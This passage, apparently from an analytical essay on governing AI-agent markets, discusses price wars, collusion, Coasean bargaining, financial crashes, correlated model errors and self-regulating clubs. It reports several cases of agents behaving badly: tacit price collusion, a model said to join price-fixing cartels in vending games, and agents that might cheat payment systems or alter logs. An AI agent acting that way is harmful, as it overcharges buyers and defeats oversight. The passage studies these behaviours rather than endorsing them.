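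The Crash, the other experiment in Agent Bazaar, shows the opposite failure. Karten and colleagues had five firms sell an identical good for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost a firm $1, and overheads were $2 a day. About 30 consumers arrived each day. Each compared the prices of one, three or five firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market permanently. As in the Lemon Market, each version had only three runs.

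When consumers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 10 of 15 for GPT 5.4 and none of 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. Their price then rose to $3.42 by the end, while the GPT firms' price rose to $3.69. The Sonnet firms' price settled at $1.94 and hardly changed.

More price comparison made matters worse. To see why, suppose that all five firms charge different prices. The table shows how many of the 30 daily consumers would buy from each firm, on average.

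| Prices each consumer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If consumers see only one price, a firm loses no customers by charging more. If they see all five, every firm except the cheapest sells nothing but still pays its overheads, so it must cut its price or close. In the experiment, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt when consumers saw all five prices, whichever model the firms ran on, even when all five had instructions to hold their prices.

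Agents that compare thousands of options make it hard for sellers to overcharge, but they can also leave too little income for several sellers to survive. This complicates the argument that such comparison will improve markets.

But the Crash is an extreme case, because the goods were identical. A hotel on the beach doesn't lose all its guests when one near the station becomes a dollar cheaper. Differences between products seem more likely to soften a price war, although Karten and colleagues expect the complexity of real markets to make the failures worse. In Lee's markets, where products differed, the average price ended below cost in only seven of 220 runs, all of them with GPT firms.

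The Crash also had no new entrants. In most real markets, a survivor charging $3.42 for something that costs $1 would soon attract competitors. Firms in the experiment also paid a 5% tax on their cash, on top of overheads. If the tax was charged daily, as the profit formula implies, a firm selling at exactly $1 would go bankrupt in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax.

### What Sonnet's success means

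A defender of self-regulation can point out that the Sonnet firms stayed in business and kept prices steady without any rule, in the same market where others collapsed. So market structure doesn't make a crash inevitable, and most principals have good reason to choose a model that avoids ruin if they can.

A sceptic can reply that the outcome depended on how Sonnet tended to set prices, which nobody had chosen to benefit the market. All five firms ran on Sonnet, so we can't infer from the result whether one Sonnet firm would survive against four Gemini firms. Sonnet also failed when consumers compared all five prices.

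It is also unclear whether the Sonnet firms were competing. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each needs about 33 cents a sale to cover its overheads, so a price of $1.33 would have been enough before tax, but they charged $1.94. Karten and colleagues call these margins thin, but a buyer might reasonably call it mild tacit collusion. We can't tell which it was from three runs without a measure of the competitive price.

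### Is a price floor collusion?

Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the crash by instructing some firms to hold their prices. These "Stabilizing Firms" had orders never to sell below cost, including overheads, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy stock cautiously. Each also reviewed its most successful past days. When consumers compared three prices and three of the five firms had these instructions, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still failed. When all five Gemini firms had them, the failure rate fell to 7%, or one firm in 15.

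Training worked better than instructing a minority of agents. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with rewards for keeping the market healthy. Its stability score, which combines firm survival and price steadiness on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Survival among the untrained firms competing with it rose from zero to 68%, and the price settled near $2.00. Each training run lasted 32 days rather than a year, and the untrained rivals were fixed copies of one model, so the result may not hold against firms that adapt.

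A firm that refuses to sell at a loss is not colluding, because it would be right to refuse even if every rival sold at a loss. A price floor of $2.00 is harder to defend when the unit cost is $1.00. If firms can hold that price only because their rivals hold it too, the arrangement works much like a cartel and buyers pay for it, even if its purpose is to prevent bankruptcies.

The floor is weaker than ordinary tacit collusion because it includes no punishment for undercutting. The instructions tell a firm not to follow a competitor's price down, so a rival can take customers from it at will. This also explains why a floor kept by a few firms tends to fail.

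In the Crash, Karten and colleagues' score rewards steady prices, surviving firms and profits, but doesn't penalize overcharging. Five firms that held the price at $3 all year without going bankrupt could score very well. An agent trained on this score might learn to avoid ruin or to fix prices, and a good result wouldn't show which it had learned. Adding consumers' gains to the score would be a simple improvement.

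### Signs in the prices

In Lee's markets, prices that settled usually did so within 30 rounds and were typically the same to the cent. Identical, steady prices are consistent with collusion, but also with perfect competition between firms with the same costs, so the first step is to compare prices with costs. When costs fall, competing firms soon lower their prices, while colluding firms can keep theirs unchanged.

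Rivals' responses to a price cut also help explain why prices are high. If they cut sharply too and everyone later returns to the old price, they were probably punishing the first seller. If nobody responds, as often happened with Claude and Gemini, inertia may be keeping prices high, and a determined new seller could bring them down. Margins would follow the German pattern if they rose when the last of several rivals adopted pricing software, but not at similar sellers without local competitors.

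A crash begins with prices below unit cost and sellers dropping out, and prices jump once few sellers remain. An analyst who looked only at the low prices would think buyers were doing well, and one who looked only at the later prices might suspect a cartel. Records of which sellers left the market, and when, distinguish a crash from healthy competition and from a cartel. Prices that are high but never settle, as with GPT in Lee's experiment, suggest badly chosen software rather than coordination.

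### What competition law reaches

Competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion, as Lee notes. Two vending agents that accept a minimum price by email appear to have made an agreement, at least if the law treats an agent's messages as its principal's. Four agents that arrive at $2.05 by watching one another's prices have not, so the law mostly doesn't cover this kind of tacit collusion, even when it costs buyers as much as a cartel would.

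The law may reach further when rivals buy their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which the supplier coordinates the firms that use its program. A supplier that promised several petrol stations higher margins if they all signed up would be much easier to pursue than stations whose programs had separately learned not to cut prices.

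Collusion can also arise between parties that aren't rivals. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without any agreement between them. For example, if agents accept the first offer they receive, a platform might learn to sell the first place and sellers might learn to raise their prices once they have it.

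Even where the law could punish conduct without an agreement, it would be hard to choose the right defendant. In Lee's mixed markets, the firm using Gemini set the high price, but the firm using DeepSeek profited most from it. A penalty for leading prices up would therefore fall mainly on a firm that gained less.

A crash is no easier to deal with legally. Laws against predatory pricing target a firm that sells below cost to drive out rivals and then raises its prices. The survivors of the Crash ended up in that position, but every firm had been undercutting the others and most lost everything, so it would be hard to prove that any of them had planned this. If the firms had agreed in advance to keep prices above cost, they might have avoided the crash but broken the law against cartels.

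## Are harms to outsiders paid for or prevented?

A market can be honest, competitive and stable and still harm people who never trade in it. Suppose Ben rents a flat for his noisy party at a fair price, and the flat matches its listing. Ben and the host are both satisfied, and the deal leaves them $10 better off between them. But the party keeps fifteen neighbours awake, each of whom would have paid $1 for a quiet night, so their combined loss is $15.

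Only guests leave ratings, so ratings don't help the neighbours. Competition may even make things worse for neighbours, because a host who turns parties away earns less than one who accepts them.

### Letting the neighbours pay for quiet

In the best-known reply, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining takes little time and money. The party is worth $10 to Ben and the host, and a quiet night is worth $15 to the neighbours. If the neighbours pay Ben and the host between $10 and $15 to call off the party, everyone is better off than if it had gone ahead.

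That assumes Ben has a right to make noise. If the neighbours have a right to quiet instead, Ben and the host would have to pay at least $15 for permission to hold a party worth $10 to them, so they won't hold it. When bargaining costs nothing, the night is quiet under either law, and the law only determines whether the neighbours have to pay for the quiet.

But bargaining does cost something. The neighbours have to find out about the party, agree on an offer and collect the money. If this costs each of them *c* dollars, they can afford to buy off the party only if

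15 × (1 − *c*) ≥ 10,

which means that *c* can be at most one third of a dollar. At a cost of 50 cents each, they have only $7.50 left to offer, and the party goes ahead. Knocking on fourteen doors costs more than 33 cents of anybody's time, so neighbours rarely make such deals.

AI agents could bring the cost of bargaining close to zero. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity, describes a society built on this possibility. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel lorries into the street. A delivery lorry's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price. A ban on lorries could not distinguish between these cases.

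### Free riders

Making bargaining easier does not make people willing to pay. If all fifteen neighbours share the $10 equally, each pays 67 cents for a quiet night worth $1. But if one refuses, the other fourteen can still stop the party for 71 cents each, and the one who refused gets the quiet night without paying. Up to four neighbours can refuse and the deal will still benefit those who pay. Everyone would like to be one of those four, but if more than five refuse, the party goes ahead. An agent that tries to get the best result for its principal may be quicker than a person to see the advantage of refusing.

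Agents may be able to partly solve this by each putting 67 cents into an escrow account that pays out only if all fifteen contribute. A neighbour who refuses then loses the quiet night too, so contributing is the better choice. But the other fourteen would still gain by making a new deal without the one who refused, and if everyone expects that, the threat of losing the quiet night isn't credible. Software can make the threat more credible than a person's word can, but only if it also stops the fourteen from opening a second account.

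Paying people not to cause harm also rewards threats to cause it. If the neighbours reliably pay $10 to stop a party, somebody who doesn't want a party can announce one every weekend to collect the money. AI agents make it easy both to issue such threats and to negotiate over them.

A right to quiet prevents this kind of extortion, but Ben then needs permission from all fifteen neighbours, and each can hold out for most of what the party is worth to him.

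### Krier's remedies

Krier's main answer to holdouts is a bargaining club. In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building, and the homeowners pool their agents. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it price for the group. Krier argues that homeowners do best by entering their true figure, because everyone receives the same price and an exaggerated figure might prevent the deal.

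He is partly right. Suppose that the party is worth $20 to Ben and the host, and that the neighbours have a right to quiet. Fourteen neighbours would accept 90 cents each, and one light sleeper needs $2.40. The total is $15, so a deal is possible. If the club asks for $15 and divides it equally, a neighbour who adds a dollar to her figure raises her own payment by only about 7 cents, so she has little reason to lie. But the light sleeper receives only $1, less than the $2.40 she needs, and would do better to leave the club. If the club instead pays everyone $2.40, the bill comes to $36, which is more than the party is worth, so it doesn't happen. Paying each neighbour their own figure would solve both problems, but it would give everyone a strong reason to exaggerate.

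Krier proposes an option fee to deal with people who persistently ask absurd prices. Owners would regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim, so at a rate of 5%, someone who demands $10 million to accept a building would owe $500,000 each time the fee fell due. This makes exaggeration expensive, but it also charges the light sleeper more than her neighbours for sleep she already had a right to. The fee would also have to be a tax to work on people who refuse to join a voluntary club, who are likely to include the worst holdouts, because the club can't collect it from them.

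The third remedy is a coalition that forms automatically. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents band together at once and name a single price for accepting the increase. This removes the work of organising, which often stops large groups of people who each lose a little from acting together. Residents have good reason to join if the factory needs their permission, because members get paid. If the residents have to pay the factory to stop, each still gains by letting the others pay, however quickly the coalition forms.

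### Self-regulation or design?

All three remedies require somebody to have already decided whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle this. He calls it a collective choice that democratic politics should make, starting from rights that courts have developed over centuries. The choice also affects the outcome of bargaining, since a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the money.

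The deals need enforcement too. If the lorry company agrees to the fee and then doesn't pay, Krier wants a court to make it pay. The Cosmos Institute published the essay with readers' comments below it, and one reader objects that a rich person's more capable agent might cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces it. Krier hopes automated auditing would make corruption riskier, and he suggests public vouchers so that poor people can afford a good agent.

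Compensation also depends on verifying identity, although Krier says less about this. If a factory compensates every resident within a mile, one person running a thousand agents could claim a thousand shares. Somebody has to check who lives there and measure how much the factory emits.

Krier calls his scheme a hybrid, which seems right. The price of a noisy night would emerge from many separate bargains, which is spontaneous order, and a voluntary club is private governance. But the rights, courts, fees and vouchers are deliberate governance design, so the essay isn't evidence that agent markets can do without designed rules. It makes a better case for rules that define who owns what and leave people to trade from there. Where the law already defines ownership and a deal affects a few people who know about it, agents could start bargaining with little new design.

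Krier also names harms that bargaining can't handle. Someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't trying to make a deal, so the state has to stop them. Ordinary trade can also cause harm that bargaining can't handle, if the harm spreads before anyone knows who will suffer.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began with an ordinary sale. The most detailed account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares.

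At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when trading was busier, even if traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

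The buyers of the first contracts included high-frequency traders, who hold few positions for long, and arbitrageurs, who bought cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares. The arbitrageurs' trades spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade that day to work out how much the middlemen could absorb. The 16 busiest accounts, which they classed as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The sale was more than twelve times the two groups' combined holdings at any point. Shortly before the price reached its low, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped further.

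By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The damage in individual shares continued. Many savers had left standing orders to sell if a price fell far enough, and there were now almost no buyers for them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

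Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. This is more worrying than a rogue program would be, because each trader kept within limits that were sensible for its owner, but the combined limits were far too small to absorb the sale.

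Faster bargaining would not have helped a saver whose broker sold her shares for less than half their earlier price. She had no part in the futures trades that started the fall. At 2:32 she didn't know she would lose money, the mutual fund company didn't know she existed, and neither could have predicted how much she would lose. Bargaining works for the noisy party because the neighbours know in advance that it will affect them and roughly what they will lose.

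### Circuit breakers

A pause stops the harm without anyone having to name the victims. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, said the five-second pause let traders return with buy orders, which led to the recovery. An exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' sequence of events is consistent with that account. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, although five seconds might be too short if major news were driving prices.

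The safeguard is a point in favour of private governance, since an exchange ran it on its own market and it worked there within seconds. But it didn't cover the shares to which the fall had spread, where some of the most extreme trades happened. The later measures were broader. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a trial, starting in June 2010, of circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a sharp price move. It also describes September 2010 rules on which trades exchanges should cancel.

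In agent markets, a trading halt has to cover linked markets as well as the one where the trouble starts. A platform that pauses its own hotel bookings doesn't protect a ticket market whose agents are reacting to the same prices. Each platform also has a reason to pause late, because it loses business if it stops trading while its rivals continue.

### Lenders before 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a harder case for defenders of self-regulation, because it involved experts with a lot of their own money at stake. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the American central bank from 1987 to 2006, had expected lenders to avoid ruinous risks to protect their shareholders. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that he was in "shocked disbelief" and accepted that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work.

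Part of the explanation is that lenders often sold their mortgages on, so that somebody else bore the loss if a borrower stopped paying. But lenders also took risks that they kept. A simple example shows why that can be profitable. A lender has $5 of its own and borrows $95, so it can lend $100. The loans have a 90% chance of earning $2 and a 10% chance of losing $20. On average they lose 20 cents. But the owners can lose only their $5, so their own average result is

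0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = $1.30.

The firm's lenders bear the other $15 of a bad result, or taxpayers do if the government rescues the firm. Lenders who saw this risk would charge more or refuse to lend, but before 2008 many missed it or expected a rescue. The losses then reached people who had never taken out or sold a mortgage, and unemployment in the United States roughly doubled to 10% by late 2009.

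The 2008 financial crisis shows that firms with a lot to lose can still take risks that others end up paying for. It doesn't show what an ungoverned market would do, because American banks were heavily regulated, and some economists blame government support for home loans and the expectation of rescues more than they blame self-interest.

An agent can be in the same position as the lender. If a company with $500 in the bank sets up an agent that can make deals worth $50,000, the company's owner keeps the profits but can lose only $500. Deposits and reputation discourage a seller from cheating, but they don't stop it from risking more than it could repay.

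### When many agents make the same mistake

Lenders before 2008 also made similar mistakes at the same time. Many assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. AI agents may be more alike than lenders were. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. On average, answers from different models scored 71% to 82% for similarity in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, even used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

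These scores overstate how similar the ideas are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 means identical, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody collected human answers for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that findings of excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline.

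A shared fondness for one metaphor also needn't lead to a shared misjudgement of prices. Forecasts are closer to the decisions that traders make. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what that implies. If *n* agents make errors of similar size and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

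*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents are worth 1.4 if ρ is about 0.68. At that level of correlation, even a million agents are worth fewer than 1.5. In the earlier sea-view example, independent errors of about $20 averaged out to 20 cents across 10,000 assistants. At a ρ of 0.68, the average error is still about $16.50. Even a ρ of 0.1 leaves an average error of more than $6.

The danger is greatest when a market depends on some traders disagreeing with the others. In May 2010 a five-second trading pause worked because buyers came back. If most agents in a market use the same model and misread the news as a reason to sell, a pause may only give more of them time to place sell orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also cites a simulation in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. In that simulation, more capable models behaved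 more alike.

Shared judgement can also be helpful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced random traders in a simulated market with agents that all ran on one family of models. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value, and this held for all three families tested. Agreement helps when the agents are right about the asset's value, because they all buy when the asset is too cheap, but it becomes dangerous when they all make the same mistake.

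Self-interest can push firms toward different language models or toward the same one. A trader who does what everyone else does earns little, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a theoretical model by Raghavan in which a firm may do better by choosing a different language model from its competitors. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone and nothing unexpected happens. Choosing a model can therefore itself create an externality.

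It is still uncertain how much this matters for real markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, calls it plausible that similar agents would all sell at once, but finds no studies of how such agents affect markets at scale.

### When losses will reach outsiders

An assessment of a particular market should start with the outsiders it could harm. If they are few, know about the deals and have an enforceable legal right, as neighbours of a holiday flat often do, bargaining or an ordinary complaint may be enough. If nobody can identify them until after the harm, the market needs a way to prevent it.

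An agent's owner can lose no more than the money behind the agent. An agent that can make deals worth a hundred times that amount therefore endangers others, even if it has never cheated anyone. Insurance or a larger deposit would reduce the danger, but only if it covers a very large loss and not just an ordinary complaint.

An agent market's links to other markets matter more than its size alone. A small market can do wide damage if larger ones copy its prices, if lenders accept its assets as security, or if its prices trigger people's standing orders. These links are what permeability means for the people harmed. It also helps to compare the largest sale one trader might make in a hurry with the most that regular buyers have ever held at once.

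Market operators can test for shared mistakes by sending the same false report to copies of the agents in a simulation and counting how many sell. If nearly all do, having many different companies behind the agents gives little protection against a shared mistake. Operators can also halt trading in the simulation for a few seconds and see whether any buyers come back.

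## Can participants make and enforce their own rules?

The five-second pause in Chicago worked because one company ran the exchange and could stop everyone's orders. Traders without a company in charge have sometimes made their own rules, as the Maghribi merchants may have done, and AI agents might do the same.

Some shared practices need no enforcement. Suppose the agents that let holiday flats all come to quote prices per night. An agent that quotes per week confuses buyers and loses bookings, so it has good reason to switch. This kind of practice is called a convention, and each trader wants to follow it as long as the others do. A rule against double booking is different, because an agent that breaks it can earn more. Somebody has to notice the breach and penalize it, and everyone would rather leave that work to somebody else.

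It also matters whom a rule serves. A ban on double booking protects guests. The same agents could ban discounts and enforce that ban just as strictly, and guests would pay more.

### A fishery run by its fishers

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people who shared a fishery without ruining it. Ruin is often expected because each fisher keeps all of any extra catch and bears only part of the damage. One of Ostrom's cases, taken from research by Fikret Berkes, is Alanya on the south coast of Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently.

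After more than ten years of trial and error, the fishers had worked out a rota. Each September they listed everyone with a licence and named the fishing spots, which they spaced so that one net did not block the next. They drew lots for starting places. Until January, the fish migrated west and each boat moved one spot east every day. Then both reversed direction. This gave everyone a turn at the good spots.

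The rota made cheating easy to catch. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would arrive early and find anyone who had taken it. The others would back him, because they wanted the same protection when their own turns came. Ostrom reports that breaches were few and that the fishers dealt with them in the local coffeehouse. They paid no inspectors, but they had some official backing. They left a copy of the list with the mayor and the police each year, and national law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements.

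From fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted, some of them for centuries, Ostrom drew eight principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
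6. Disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones that govern themselves.

Alanya met only some of these, and Ostrom rated its arrangements fragile, partly because its membership had no clear boundary. Two other Turkish fisheries in the book, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, met hardly any and failed.

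### Diamond dealers and stockbrokers

Diamond dealers in New York have long traded valuable stones on a handshake and a blessing. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein explained how this worked in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of the Diamond Dealers Club promised to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of to court. The club received about 150 disputes a year and resolved most of them by conciliation before a hearing.

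The penalties were graduated. If a dealer who lost in arbitration paid, the case stayed secret, so one bad deal didn't have to ruin him. If he refused, the club posted his picture on its wall, and diamond exchanges in other countries did the same. The club could also suspend or expel him. A dealer shut out of the exchanges had few other places to trade, and he lost standing in a close community where his children might have hoped to take over the business. The law helped here too, since New York's courts would enforce the arbitrators' awards.

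London's early stockbrokers had less help from the law. A 1734 law made many of their contracts, including bets on future prices, void in court, but they kept making them. The economist Edward Stringham's *Private Governance* (2015) describes how the brokers who met at Jonathan's coffee house shunned defaulters and called them "lame ducks". In 1801 they turned their meeting place into an exchange with formal membership. This is unusually good evidence for self-regulation because the law worked against the contracts. But the brokers still needed the courts to punish theft and enforce ordinary debts.

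### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is harder to govern privately because most of the people at risk are outsiders. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO inspects and grades each plant roughly every two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives learned one another's grades. The grades also affected what a company paid for insurance.

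Each nuclear company had reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, because another serious accident anywhere might have closed everyone's reactors. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years that followed, but government regulation also became stricter, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the government's willingness to shut a plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left.

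### A code without penalties

Chemical companies had a similar motive after a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989 and required members to sign it. But firms reported on their own progress, no outside inspectors checked their reports, and no firm is known to have lost its membership over the code in its first decade.

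Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and after the code began they improved more slowly than non-members.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for the possibility that the firms that joined had harder problems to fix. They found a worse result. Plants of member firms released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants of non-members. One explanation is that membership improved every member's reputation, so dirty firms gained the most from joining and had the least reason to change afterwards.

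The chemical firms shared a reputation, just as the reactor operators did. But INPO also had inspectors, grades that peers could see, and the backing of an insurer and a regulator that could close a plant. A shared reputation doesn't seem to be enough without some of these.

### Rules that worked against customers

In the early 1970s Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the title. The first lawyer quoted 1% of the price, the minimum on the county bar association's fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the schedule was price-fixing.

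Stockbrokers had done much the same. The 1792 agreement that led to the New York Stock Exchange set a minimum commission, and the exchange kept fixed rates until regulators abolished them in 1975. An exchange can therefore overcharge investors even while it protects them from defaulting brokers.

The Virginia lawyers could enforce their own rules because they knew who the members were, could see one another's fees, and had a state bar that could discipline anyone who undercut the others. House buyers would have been better off if that enforcement had been weaker.

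### What clubs need and what agents have

The trades that kept their rules had identifiable members, most of whom stayed for years. Members or inspectors could see what the others were doing. Penalties started small and increased to exclusion from something valuable, and a court, a regulator or a mayor usually backed the rules.

Agents can monitor each other more easily than people can. An agent can log every offer and payment it makes, and software can search the logs of a thousand members overnight. News of an expulsion could reach everyone in seconds, whereas a diamond exchange had to post pictures of expelled members abroad. A club might also inspect members' code and refuse any agent with instructions to cheat. But members usually keep their own logs and could alter them, and the instructions they show the club may not be the ones their agents run on. Reading a language model's code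 also reveals little about how it will behave, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably.

Stable membership is more of a problem. A principal can escape expulsion or a bad rating by starting a new agent. Even an honest member's agent may behave differently after an update. For example, Claude Opus 5 joined price-fixing cartels in every vending game, but its successor refused to. And if a club gives each agent a vote, one principal can start a hundred copies and outvote everyone else.

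Exclusion hurts only if the alternatives are worse. In the earlier example, a seller of holiday flats earns $10 a round honestly and could gain an extra $40 by one fraud. At a continuation weight of 0.9, its future business is worth

10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $90

today. If expulsion from a club ends all of that, fraud doesn't pay. If the seller can earn $7 a round in another market, expulsion costs it only $3 a round, or $27 in total, and fraud does pay. A diamond dealer had almost nowhere else to go, but an agent may find another market in seconds.

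An agent has no property, family or standing to lose, so a fine works only if the principal pays it and the principal or the agent then changes how the agent behaves. In Yang and colleagues' study, sellers kept inventing product features while their sales fell, which suggests that losses don't automatically lead to such a change.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the members are the principals rather than their agents. A hotel company can belong to a club for decades while it replaces its software every few months. It has one vote however many agents it runs, and it has money and a reputation to lose. Such a club would resemble the diamond dealers' club, except that agents would monitor the members and spread the news. Somebody would still have to check who the principals are.

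### How groups of agents settle on a convention

Agents can form conventions without help. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions never mentioned a group.

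Groups of agents on all four models, from 2023 and 2024, settled on a single letter. Groups on three of the models took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in about the same number of rounds.

The groups also developed preferences that individual agents did not have. When the choice was between Q and M, agents running on one Llama model at first picked each about half the time. By their third meeting, they picked M 56% of the time. They had reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, went on to choose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, agents had more success with it and used it more.

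This process could cost guests money if the letters stood for two ways of quoting a price, with and without the cleaning fee. A test of any single agent would have found nothing wrong. Baronchelli, who took part in the study, points out that nobody authorised the terms that come to prevail across all the agents' bargains, even though somebody authorised each bargain.

Conventions can also be fragile. The researchers planted agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the group. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among the AI agents it ranged from 67% down to 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48. Where the threshold is that low, a seller could change a market's customs with only a few agents.

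Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models had seen such games described in their training data and were repeating the known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the three researchers answered that the models, when asked, said they were playing against one partner. The models also said the best strategy was to keep the first letter that worked, which would have stopped a whole group from agreeing. The reply is persuasive about how agreement spread. The dispute hardly matters for markets, because agents in real trade will have been trained on the same text.

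A more serious limit is that all the agents wanted the same thing. Lee and colleagues make the related criticism that the agents were nearly identical and had no separate objectives. No agent ever gained by breaking the convention, so the study doesn't show whether agents can uphold a rule that some of them want to break.

### Agents on a shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The stock doubles each month up to that limit. Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they catch much more, the fish soon run out. Two other versions replaced the lake, one with a pasture and one with a river.

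GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, sustained the shared resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the smaller models used it up almost at once. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined an established GPT-4o group, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Persuasion was their only option, because they could not fine or exclude it.

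In the later paper *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues let agents elect a leader each round from candidates with competing plans. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare by 55% and survival time by 129%. The leader could announce a limit and report how much each agent had caught, but each agent still decided its own catch and faced no penalty, so the gain came from better coordination and the public reporting of catches. The researchers also made some candidates selfish and others altruistic, and real principals may not deploy any altruistic agents.

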